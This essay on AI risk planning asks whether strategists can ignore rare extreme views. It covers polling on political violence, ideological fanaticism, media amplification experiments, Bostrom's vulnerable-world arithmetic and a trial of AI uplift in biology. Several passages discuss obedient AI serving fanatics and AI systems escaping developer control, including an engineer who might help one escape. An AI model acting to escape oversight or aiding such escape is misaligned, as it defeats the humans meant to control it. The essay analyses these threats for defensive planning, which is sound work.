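# Whether AI risk strategy can ignore fringe views, and what changes when extreme views spread

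## What counts as a fringe view, and why AI risk planners should care

AI risk planners work out how artificial intelligence could kill or permanently harm very large numbers of people, and choose which of those dangers to spend effort on. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the worst cases, in which all or almost all humans die, by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. What private people want matters most for small groups, but it also matters for states if people with the same wishes come to run one.

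Suppose a team of five has two years of funding. Its plan so far covers AI systems that escape human control, theft of the most capable models, and coups that rely on AI. One member wants to add people who would deliberately use AI for extreme harm, such as torturing their enemies without end. A colleague objects that almost nobody wants this, and that anyone who studies it can't work on the rest of the plan. The colleague may be right, but the team hasn't checked how many people want it, and that number matters to the decision only if the danger rises and falls with it.

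### Rare, extreme, powerful

Everyday words like "fringe" and "extremist" mix up three properties of a view: how few people hold it, how much harm it endorses, and how much its holders can do.

A fringe view is one that only a small share of a stated population holds. It may be true or false, and dangerous or harmless. Its prevalence is the share of a stated population that holds it at a stated time. In late 2025 the US polling organisation PRRI asked Americans whether killing a political opponent can be justified when people on their own side do it. Five per cent agreed, according to PRRI's *Americans Point to Political Leaders Failing to Condemn Their Followers’ Violent Rhetoric*. In PRRI's *Political Violence Webinar Slides 2026*, 84% of people aged 65 and over completely disagreed, against 59% of adults under 30. The other 41% of those younger adults don't all support such killings, because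 someone who doesn't completely disagree may still mostly disagree. An estimate of how common this view is therefore has to specify the population, the date and which answers count as holding it.

An extreme view endorses severe harm to others or rejects basic limits on violence, however many people hold it. Althaus and co-authors (2026) note in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that "extremism" typically describes anti-establishment movements at the edge of society, which implies that extreme views are rare. They avoid the term partly because they also worry about ideologies with a mass following and state support.

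Power here means money, office, weapons and access to advanced AI, and a very small group can have a lot of it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay about technology figures who are untroubled by the thought that AIs might push humanity aside. The essayist, David A. Price, calls this a niche position in the AI world with influential believers. He names Larry Page, co-founder of Google, and Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. Being untroubled by such a future is very different from wanting anyone killed. Still, the position deserves attention because some of its believers are influential, even though a poll of the general public might find almost no support for it.

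The combinations call for different treatment. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which Critch and Tsimerman date to 1991, is rare and harmless. Its supporters think people should stop having children so that humanity dies out. The goal sounds drastic, but the view isn't extreme, because they don't propose hurting anyone.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, was dangerous even though it had so few members that a national opinion survey would hardly have detected them. Althaus and co-authors describe its attempt to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity, and in 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

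The same essay gives support for the death penalty for leaving Islam as an example of a view that is both common and extreme. Based on a 2013 Pew Research survey, it estimates that around 350 million of the world's two billion Muslims support that penalty, though Pew did not poll in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Support for political violence in the United States is an example closer to the AI companies. In the Harvard Youth Poll (2025), 39% of young Americans accepted political violence in at least one circumstance, most often when the government violates individual rights. PolitiFact reports polling by the Chicago Project on Security and Threats and NORC in which more than 27% of Democrats said violence was justified to remove Donald Trump from office, and 22% of Republicans said it was justified to keep trans women out of girls' sports. These figures are several times PRRI's 5%. How extreme such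 views are depends a good deal on the question's wording, because "violence" can mean a shove or a murder, and respondents may picture a tyrant or a rival candidate.

A fringe view can undergo mainstreaming, meaning that it gains many holders, can be expressed openly without social penalty, or wins backing from people in power. Althaus and co-authors note that the Communists and Nazis in Weimar Germany together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. Extreme views can also lose support. The same authors put Ku Klux Klan membership at 3 to 5 million in the 1920s and a few thousand today. Prevalence figures therefore become outdated, and in a period of upheaval this may happen within one planning cycle.

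The term "ideological fanaticism" describes people more than single opinions. Althaus and co-authors define it as three traits found together: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees, and the most dangerous form needs all three. Their hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" holds monstrous beliefs but lacks certainty, so he could still change his mind. Strong conviction alone doesn't qualify either. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he rejected violence and sought allies across racial lines.

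They estimate very roughly that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of the world, are fanatics. That range rests mainly on survey support for ideological violence, and they grant that it depends on where one draws the line. The three authoritarian states they regard as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) account for about 0.5% of global GDP. On these estimates, fanatics are numerous but mostly weak, the reverse of Price's technology figures.

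### Four kinds of view

The team's proposed new item turns out to contain several things, and they don't all involve AI in the same way.

Some people wish extreme punishment on those they consider evil. This wish stems from retributivism, the belief that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Retributivism shapes most people's sense of justice, but most would punish only a few serious offenders and would end the punishment at some point. The worrying version drops both limits. Althaus and co-authors surveyed people in six countries and found that a noticeable minority endorsed it.

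Other people wish for human extinction, or for AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. The organiser, Dan Faggella, told a dissenting guest that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the guest, so at least Faggella considers the view fringe. The newsletter edition, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, calls the subculture "growing in importance", which is a reporter's judgement and not a count. People with such wishes range from philosophers who would accept a peaceful handover to those who would like everyone dead, and only the far end is extreme. Critch and Tsimerman imagine how that end might grow. In their scenario, players compete online to simulate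 atrocities, talk of destroying humanity spreads as a joke that anyone can disown, and some people come to wish for it sincerely, hidden by the jokes. They give no data on whether any of this is happening.

The third kind of fringe view, support for violence against AI developers, is directed at AI itself. Someone could burn down an executive's house with a bottle of petrol, whereas punishing enemies for eternity or ending the species would need very capable technology. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, finds that threatening rhetoric is also aimed at data centres and at the local officials who decide on their construction.

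Fringe views are different from ordinary opposition. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of US adults opposed new data centres in their area, which is a common view and not an extreme one. After the attacks of April 2026, AFP reported in *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, published by The Straits Times, that campaign groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI now fear the public will link them to violence. But planners can also make the mistake of dismissing the violent talk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* warns that the frustration behind the memes and comments is more widespread than AI safety people seem to realise. That frustration doesn't amount to widespread support for arson, but any such support would have to come from people who feel it.

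Conspiracy beliefs, which hold that a group is secretly working to cause harm, can make such violence seem justified. For example, someone might believe that the heads of AI companies have a secret plan to kill most of humanity. This belief does not itself call for violence, but a person who accepts it may come to see an attack as self-defence, even if they are not cruel. Such a belief can also be partly based on fact, since a few prominent people have said that they would not mind AI superseding us. Ordinary worry about extinction is different because it does not require a hidden plot, and hundreds of scientists and developers have publicly warned of the risk.

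### Why the operator's aims matter

Much technical work on AI safety tries to produce intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good. The notion comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares such a system to a human assistant trying their hardest to do what their employer wants. He presents this as a narrow definition, which covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing and leaves deciding what is right as a separate problem. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he describes the failure case as a system that works at cross purposes to people, for example one that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

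If the work succeeds, that failure goes away, but the outcome still depends on the operator's own purposes. This would be good with most operators and dreadful with a few. Althaus and co-authors suggest that the worst futures may come from fanatics who control obedient AI. They explain that in the past, one person or a small group could do only limited harm without control of a state, but an obedient superintelligent system could give them that power directly.

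There are two replies. One is to build AI that does what its operator would want after learning more and thinking harder. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who doubts that this makes the world safe because some people intend nasty things and would still intend them if they knew more. The other reply is to train AI on fixed principles that no single user can override, and Anthropic already trains models on a written set of principles. This looks more promising and gives a reason to doubt that future systems will simply obey, but it moves the problem to whoever writes the principles.

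None of this shows how likely a person with such aims is to ever command such a system. Althaus and co-authors themselves think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. If they are right, the danger comes mainly from theft, a coup, or someone already inside a leading company or government.

### Three positions

The debate over whether planners can ignore fringe views has no single founding text. The arguments are scattered across writing on AI alignment, research on political violence, survey methodology and essays on the long-run future, and most of the writers were answering other questions. The three positions below are reconstructions and do not represent organised camps.

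The team could leave fringe views aside because few people hold them, fewer would act on them, and hardly any of those people have the means. Secure storage for AI models and safeguards against coups also work regardless of a misuser's motive, so the team can protect against fanatics without studying them. Matthew Barnett's prediction that future technology will mostly serve ordinary consumption gives this view some support, though he was arguing a different point. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus finds the prediction plausible but still worries, because people who consider suffering good would try to create it.

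Or the team could prepare for such views however few people hold them. Aum Shinrikyo didn't need a mass following to do harm. In a world of eight billion people, a wish shared by one in a million still has 8,000 holders. If just one of them could carry it out with the right machine, it hardly matters whether 8,000 people share the wish or 8 million. But this approach has no natural stopping point, because there are endlessly many horrible things that somebody might want, and a team of five can't plan for all of them.

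The team could instead start by measuring prevalence. Althaus and co-authors lean this way at one point, writing that the practical importance of their concerns "depends in part on how prevalent such worldviews actually are". A wish shared by one adult in ten can turn up in a legislature, a company's workforce, or a public vote on what AI may do, while one shared by one in a million will rarely get that far except by force or luck, and requires different defences. But measuring takes time and money, and the team wastes both if it would make the same plan whatever the answer, or if it can't distinguish sincere believers from people clicking through the survey for pay.

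## The case for leaving fringe views aside

The colleague who wants to drop the new item from the team's plan can put the objection as an argument:

1. Attention is scarce, so time spent on a fringe view comes out of the time for other dangers.
2. Few people hold the view.
3. Few of those people have influence or will get it.
4. Other risks from AI are larger.
5. Attention may itself spread the view.

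Therefore the team should leave the view aside.

The argument for leaving fringe views aside compares uses of time, so it requires that time is scarce and that there is something better to spend it on. Rarity and lack of influence are reasons to think the danger is small, and either might be enough alone, since a view with many powerless holders can do as little harm as a view with almost no holders. The worry about spreading the view is separate, because it would be a reason not to study the view even if the team had unlimited time. So the argument can still hold if one premise fails, though it then covers fewer views or supports a weaker conclusion.

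### Scarce attention

A team of five has 120 person-months over two years, so if one member spends a month on fringe views, the team gives up less than 1% of its time. Limited time is therefore a reason to spend little on the question until the team has grounds to spend more, but it isn't a reason to spend nothing. A first look, such as an afternoon reading existing surveys, would displace almost no other work.

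Before studying fringe views, a team would do better to ask whether the findings could change its plan. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, concedes that most of the measures it recommends are not novel. Some of these work whatever a misuser's motive, such as information security and limits on who can get large amounts of computing power. If the team is already going to work on those, a month spent learning what fanatics believe may leave its plan unchanged.

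Some of their other proposals do depend on what people believe. They want political institutions that fanatics can't capture once AI matches human abilities, and they want developers to shape AI systems to be wise and benevolent. A developer is unlikely to test whether a model would help torture someone without end unless somebody has considered that a user might ask. So the point about scarce attention is stronger for a team that guards models against theft than for one that decides what models should refuse to do.

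### Few holders

The colleague probably hasn't seen a survey. When people have never met anyone who holds a view, or know that most people see very little extreme material online, they tend to infer that the view is rare. There is decent evidence that most people do see very little such material.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of what people encounter on social media and the web. Fewer than 10% of YouTube viewers saw any video from an extremist channel in autumn 2020, and 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to such channels between July and December of that year. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. Large absolute numbers can hide how small a share of people's overall exposure such content makes up. Posts by a Russian troll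 operation reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but they made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed.

Most of the people in the small group went looking for the material. Viewers of extremist YouTube channels were more likely than others to have already expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to an extremist channel's videos. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because it moved to similar sites. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research who co-wrote the review, called it "very, very rare" for someone to come to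 YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

This supports the colleague's case for leaving fringe views aside. If recommendation systems regularly turned ordinary viewers into extremists, a view with few holders today could have many by next year, but the evidence suggests that people don't usually become extremists this way. But Budak and coauthors want researchers and platforms to pay more attention to the small group, because they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest where consumption is highest. They add that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than the original posts reach.

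The figures cover only 2016 to 2023 and come mostly from the United States and Western Europe. The authors expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms put less effort into moderation there. Most of the studies also miss what people see inside mobile apps. Platforms have been cutting researchers' access to data, which makes it harder to check whether the pattern still holds.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is, and Scientific American describes a vigorous debate over the size of the misinformation problem. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reply directly to the argument from low numbers. They argue that misinformation is common enough to matter under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour. The first claim does little to weaken the colleague's argument. A definition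 broad enough to make misinformation common will include a lot of ordinary misleading material, and the prevalence of such material doesn't show that many people want their enemies tortured.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation, but they think polarisation and mistrust make people willing to believe it. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that misinformation also contributes to polarisation and mistrust. If either side is right, a count of current believers may understate how many people would adopt a fringe view if they encountered it, because the mistrust that makes it attractive is already there.

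Online exposure is also a poor guide to wishes that people pick up elsewhere, though it is a fair guide to the reach of organised extremism. Someone can wish eternal torment on the wicked without ever having visited an extremist website, because religion and ordinary anger are enough to give people the idea. For such wishes, the premise would be false if a survey found that one adult in ten held the view and careless answers didn't produce the result. Althaus and co-authors found that a noticeable minority endorses endless punishment, which already puts the premise in doubt for that view.

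### Little influence

Even if the view is not so rare, the colleague can still say that its holders will never be in charge of anything important. Althaus and co-authors supply much of the case for this. They think fanatical movements will probably lose in the long run, although they worry about fanatics much more than the colleague does.

Fringe movements start from a weak position. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of global GDP, NATO is the world's strongest military alliance, and the leading AI companies are mostly American. History is also encouraging, since Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost World War II and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed.

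Fanatics also have trouble finding allies. Communists despise religious fundamentalists as superstitious, fundamentalists despise communists as godless, and ethno-nationalists from different countries often fight each other. All of them tend to see moderates as weak or corrupt. But they can cooperate when it suits them. Stalin and Hitler did so for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact, and Althaus and co-authors see a loose alliance forming between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, whose ideologies have little in common.

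Dogmatism leads to serious mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused one of the deadliest famines in history, and Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". ISIS wasted resources on the strategically worthless town of Dabiq because a prophecy had placed the final battle there. Yet the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, and Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket. Althaus and co-authors explain that a fanatical regime can let its engineers think freely about whatever brings power while enforcing dogma everywhere else, and that it can steal technology from more open societies. Both methods could work for AI. A regime that stole a trained model, for example, would not need to repeat the research behind it.

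Skilled people also leave repressive regimes. Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis helped the Allies defeat them. More than 70% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there, and many skilled Russians have left their country since 2022. A regime can prevent this by closing its borders, as wartime Germany did and North Korea still does.

These weaknesses take time to bring a regime down. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years despite them. Althaus and co-authors accept that slow science and emigration will matter little if fanatics get the most powerful AI first. They also fear that such AI would let a regime crush all opposition and rule indefinitely. Even without such AI, protest at home never removed the most totalitarian rulers. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

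A movement that fails to conquer the world can also keep part of it. North Korea has an economy of about $30 billion and is no threat to take over anything, but other countries leave it alone, partly because of the damage it could do to them. Althaus and co-authors apply the same reasoning to the far future. Fanatics who ended up with only 1% of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale, so the claim that they will probably lose is much less reassuring than it first appears.

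A lack of influence today is also weak evidence about influence later. Most of the fanatics who have ruled countries took power by coup or revolution, and the Holocaust came less than 25 years after the founding of the Nazi party.

The larger problem for the colleague is that all these weaknesses belong to movements that want to run countries, and they don't apply to a senior employee of an AI company who holds an extreme view. Such a person already has a strong position, so they may need few allies or none. They may also reason very well about engineering, and they have no subjects who could emigrate. To rely on this premise, the team has to ask who holds the view as well as how many people do. The premise would be false if even one holder ran a leading AI company or a nuclear state. The obvious people to check are the technology figures who are untroubled by AI displacing humanity.

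### Larger risks elsewhere

The claim that other AI risks are larger is hard to test because none of these catastrophes has happened yet, but history is a partial guide. Althaus and co-authors judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. By their classification, fanatical actors caused about 174 million deaths in that period, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence. They acknowledge that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable.

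The count also leaves out accidental famines and epidemics, so it can show which sorts of killer have been worst but not whether deliberate harm is a bigger danger than accidents. The team needs that comparison to rank fanatics against AI systems that escape control. Althaus and co-authors defend the omission by arguing that technology steadily removes accidental harm, so the wishes of powerful people will increasingly decide what happens. This is plausible for hunger and disease, but for AI they are assuming the point in dispute, since a system that escaped its developers' control would be a new and very large source of unintended harm.

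The ranking also depends on values. The colleague can make a good case for putting escaped AI systems first if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but the order may reverse if extreme suffering is worse. Althaus and co-authors think that deliberately caused suffering plausibly makes up most of the expected future harm. A ruler who wanted people to suffer would presumably cause much more suffering than one who merely didn't care. Two planners could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether this premise is true.

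Treating the risks as separate is also a mistake. The team already plans to work on coups. Althaus and co-authors suggest that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt one, but that their rule could bring orders of magnitude more suffering. Suppose that one would-be coup leader in ten is a fanatic, that all of them are equally likely to succeed, and that a fanatic's rule would be 100 times as bad as anyone else's. Fanatics would then account for about 92% of the expected harm from coups. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, a team that works on coups and ignores fanatics would miss most of the expected harm. Something similar holds for war, which fanatics make more likely because they often can't compromise over what they hold sacred.

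The colleague could be right about which risk is larger and still be wrong about where to spend the next month. If many people already study how AI systems escape control and almost nobody studies who might want to misuse obedient ones, a month on the smaller risk could achieve more. The colleague has to compare how much good one more month of work would do on each risk, which depends only partly on the risk's total size.

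### Attention that spreads the view

If studying a fringe view helps it spread, the team would be doing harm as well as wasting time. The fullest version of this worry concerns journalism. Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, argued that reporters who covered the American far right in 2016 gave it a reach it could never have achieved alone. The white nationalist Richard Spencer had been using the label "alt-right" since 2008, but few people outside some insular websites knew it. In August 2016, Hillary Clinton gave a speech that tied Donald Trump's campaign to the movement, and the press covered the speech for weeks.

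Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, and the journalists among them agreed that they had given far-right figures an enormous platform. Ashley Feinberg, then a writer at *Wired*, told her that without reporters "there's no way they would have gotten the attention they did". Phillips also drew on an analysis of news coverage and Twitter links by Faris and colleagues. They found that far-right outlets influenced what the mainstream press covered but needed *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and CNN to carry their messages to a national audience.

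That is good evidence that coverage made the movement better known, but much weaker evidence that it made more people agree with the movement. Interviews and link patterns can't show what would have happened without the coverage, and Phillips herself writes that Clinton was responding to a movement whose influence was already growing.

An experiment can separate the two. Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, used interviews that Sky News broadcast in 2018 with the far-right activists Blair Cottrell in Australia and Tommy Robinson in Britain. They randomly assigned about 5,000 people in each country to hear either a short audio extract from the interview or a weather report. In Britain, some heard a version in which the interviewer challenged Robinson's claims. Participants then said how much they agreed with the activist's statements and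 estimated what share of the country agreed.

People who heard an unchallenged interview agreed more with the activist, by 3 to 5 percentage points. That figure is the average shift on a scale of agreement, not the share of listeners who were converted. When the interviewer pushed back, agreement neither rose above nor fell below the weather-report group's level. Both interviews led listeners to think that more of their compatriots shared the activist's views, though the effect was smaller after the challenged one. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the clip to Sky News or to a YouTube channel.

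So amplification does happen, at least for a few minutes after a single clip. For good ethical reasons, Bolet and Foos corrected the activists' claims as soon as participants had answered, so they couldn't measure whether the effect lasted. The statements were about immigration, crime and Islam, and a large minority of Australians seemed to agree with them already. The experiment doesn't show whether a wish for human extinction would gain nothing from an interview because listeners find it repellent, or gain more because they have never heard anyone defend it.

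Phillips advises reporters to ask whether a story has already spread beyond the community it concerns, whether coverage would benefit the public, and whether it could cause harm. She also wants them to say roughly how many people are involved and to avoid vague phrases like "the trolls". These are sensible professional judgements, but they are separate from her evidence and based on experience rather than trials. Phillips doesn't recommend general silence. She warns that if a reporter stays silent, worse information may fill the gap, another reporter may cover the story badly, or a poisonous ideology may flourish unopposed.

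For planners, the worry applies much more to publicity than to study. A memo that five people read has almost no audience, and it doesn't put a persuasive activist on the air. Applying Phillips's test also requires finding out how far the view has already spread, which the team couldn't do if it followed the colleague's argument. A published survey would need more care. If hearing one activist makes people think that his views are popular, a headline about millions of people sharing some horrible wish may well do the same. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments read such a headline, but it is a good reason to report such findings soberly and leave out the most quotable versions.

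### Which views the argument still covers

The colleague's argument works as a default for some views, though new evidence can overturn it. It applies to a view that meets four conditions. An actual count must show that only a small share of the population holds it. None of the holders can be in or near a position of control at a leading AI company, in an army or in a government. They must be unable to do great harm without a mass following. Finally, the defences the team is building anyway must work against them whatever their motive. The team can then skip studying the beliefs, but it still has to build the defences.

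Strategists can clearly leave aside the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, because its plan fails unless practically everyone joins. They can't leave aside the wish to see AI replace humanity, at least in the circles where influential people hold it. For now, they can't ignore the wish for endless punishment either, because the available survey evidence suggests that it isn't rare. Support for violence against AI developers needs attention for a different reason, which is that one person acting alone can do harm such as burning down a house.

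The team has a reason to work quietly on a view the public hasn't heard of, because discussing it openly could amplify it. That reason is much weaker once politicians are repeating the view on television.

A view can also stop qualifying, so someone has to recount its holders and check again who they are, sooner than planned if a political crisis breaks out or a well-known person takes up the cause. The condition about a mass following should also be rechecked whenever the technology improves, because a group that needed thousands of helpers last year may need far fewer once capable AI systems can do their work.

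## Working out how many believers it takes to do harm

The team of five can't tell whether 8,000 believers are too few to matter until it knows what they would have to do. Someone with a destructive enough tool needs no help. A plot needs a handful of people who can find and trust each other. Believers who want to take over a government or an AI company need the right positions and many people who will obey them. Changing the law by voting takes millions of supporters.

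### One capable person

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce one, and that it will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world becomes far better at policing and at cooperation between states. He treats this as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

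Part of the danger comes from what Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Threats of punishment won't stop all of them, even if every attacker is certain to get caught.

Bostrom illustrates the idea by imagining a world in which an atomic bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined world, any inventive science student could soon work out the method. No single person could devastate civilisation, because building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities would still be very difficult. But Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

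The motives of people in the apocalyptic residual would vary. Bostrom mentions ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions, and curiosity about what would happen. These people aren't a movement and need not share a view, so a survey about any one extreme view would miss most of them.

How likely an attack is depends on how many people have the means. Suppose that N people have access to a destructive capability, and that each of them independently uses it with probability f over some period. Each person refrains with probability 1 − f, so everyone refrains with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that at least one person uses it is therefore

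P = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

Bostrom thinks it's plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. He offers no data for this, but one in a million is a convenient number to try.

| People with access (N) | Risk if f is 1 in a million | Risk if f is 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

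The risk depends on f times N, the expected number of people who will use the capability. When that number is far below one, it roughly equals the probability that anyone uses the capability, so halving f halves the risk. When it is ten or more, someone will almost certainly use it, and halving f changes the risk very little.

The probability f is the prevalence of a view multiplied by the share of its holders who would act on it. It is one in a million if one person in ten holds the view and one holder in 100,000 would act, or if one person in 100,000 holds it and one holder in ten would act. The colleague who calls a view rare has therefore estimated only the prevalence, and the share of holders who would act is harder to find out.

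Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. In his example, someone invents a technology with which an average person can easily kill at least a million people, and he considers it roughly equally likely that the true figure is a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by about four orders of magnitude. Halving the residual shrinks it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, since the base-ten logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. This prevents a catastrophe only if the number of attackers needed is between the residual's old and new sizes, which has a probability of 0.3 divided by 4, or about 7.5%. Bostrom doesn't give this arithmetic, but the result is in the middle of his range.

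The colleague still has reason to track fringe views while few people can use a dangerous technology. The argument that halving the number of such people barely helps applies to technologies that practically anyone can use. Bostrom himself thinks that closer screening of job applicants could make a real difference in the first few years of a dangerous biological technology, when only specialists in a certain type of lab can use it. This fits the top row of the table, where the risk falls in proportion to f. Once access is wide, it is mostly too late for knowing who holds a view to help.

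### When people don't act independently

The formula makes two important errors. It assumes that everyone with access is equally likely to act, and that each person decides independently of the others.

People who want to cause a catastrophe may look for jobs that give them the means. If they are a hundred times as common among a lab's thousand employees as in the general population, the chance that the lab employs at least one rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Good screening lowers that chance. A survey of the general public can't show which effect is stronger.

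People's decisions can also share a cause, such as a war or a charismatic preacher. Suppose that nobody would act in half of all possible futures, and that each person has a one in 500,000 chance of acting in the other half. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attack among a million users falls from 63% to 43%, because the attacks are concentrated in half of the futures.

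The effect of bunching depends on how many attacks a catastrophe requires. Bunching helps slightly if one release of a pathogen is enough, but it makes catastrophe far more likely if ten or more attacks are needed. If attacks are fully independent and one is expected on average, the chance of ten or more is roughly one in nine million. If there is instead a 1% chance of a wave of about a hundred attacks and otherwise none, the average is the same, but the chance of ten or more is about 1%. Copycats could produce such a wave. Bostrom expects people to be especially likely to take a destructive action once it is on everybody's mind, as it would be after the first attack.

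The risk also depends on how long people have access. If a thousand users each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing harm every year, the risk over fifty years is about 5%. But real people's chances aren't independent from year to year. If a few users are dangerous and the rest would never do harm, and the same thousand keep their access throughout, later years add much less risk than the early ones.

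Harm can also come from people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each member acts on their own estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the whole group. Suppose the step would be harmful, and each member has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If five members judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%.

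The same access formula applies here, with honest error in place of malice. The three philosophers recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, and often hold back when the others have held back. That is sensible advice for conscientious scientists, but someone who is certain of being right won't follow it.

The curse matters when considering people who want AI to replace humanity. An engineer who sincerely thinks AI systems would be worthy successors might help one escape its developer's control and see this as a kindness. Such a person may not want to hurt anyone, so a survey about violence or punishment wouldn't find them. The team would need to ask what outcome people want and whether they would bring it about without anyone's permission.

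### A small organised group

Some harms are too much work for one person. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five moderately skilled people a year to build and is bulky and fairly weak. He thinks most cities might well survive in such a world, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would be a much greater threat than it is now. If a year's work by five people instead produced a biological agent that could kill billions after release at a single point, he expects that some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

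Bostrom's evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would likely have used them. This supports the claim that some organised people want such weapons. It is weaker support for "within a few years", because neither group managed to cause destruction on anything like that scale, and a group doing secret laboratory work for a year has many chances to fail, quarrel or attract the police.

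A group's size is a poor guide to what it will attempt. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, ISIS likely had tens of thousands of fighters at its peak and a budget of perhaps $2 billion. It wanted to rule territory, while the much smaller Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause a global pandemic.

The number of believers can matter more for groups than for lone attackers. Suppose 8,000 people worldwide share some horrible wish, and 80 of them have useful training in biology. Those 80 could form about 24 million different teams of five. If there were half as many believers, and the same share had training, the 40 trained people could form only about 658,000 teams. If every possible team were equally likely to form, the risk would fall by a factor of about 36.5.

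Real teams form when a recruiter goes looking for people, or when a website or religious community has already gathered them, rather than by lottery. For a good recruiter who needs only four suitable people, it makes little difference whether the world contains 40 or 80. A low count is therefore most reassuring when the believers are scattered and have no way to find each other. The team assessing the risk should ask whether the holders of a view have a meeting place, because 200 people in one chat group could be more dangerous than 8,000 who each think they are alone.

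### How far AI lowers the skill needed

AI could change this calculation in two ways, either of which would let one person do what previously took a group. It could increase N by giving ordinary people abilities that only experts had, and it could do the work of missing team members.

The best experimental evidence on biology comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Together, the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it.

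The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but they may have helped somewhat with the individual tasks. The AI group did better in four of the five, and in a later analysis of all the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. But plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62, which would be a large benefit.

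The trial is decent evidence that in the summer of 2025 a chatbot didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group finished that the trial couldn't detect a moderate change in the chance that an unusually gifted or patient novice succeeds, and those are the novices the team is worried about. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared yet.

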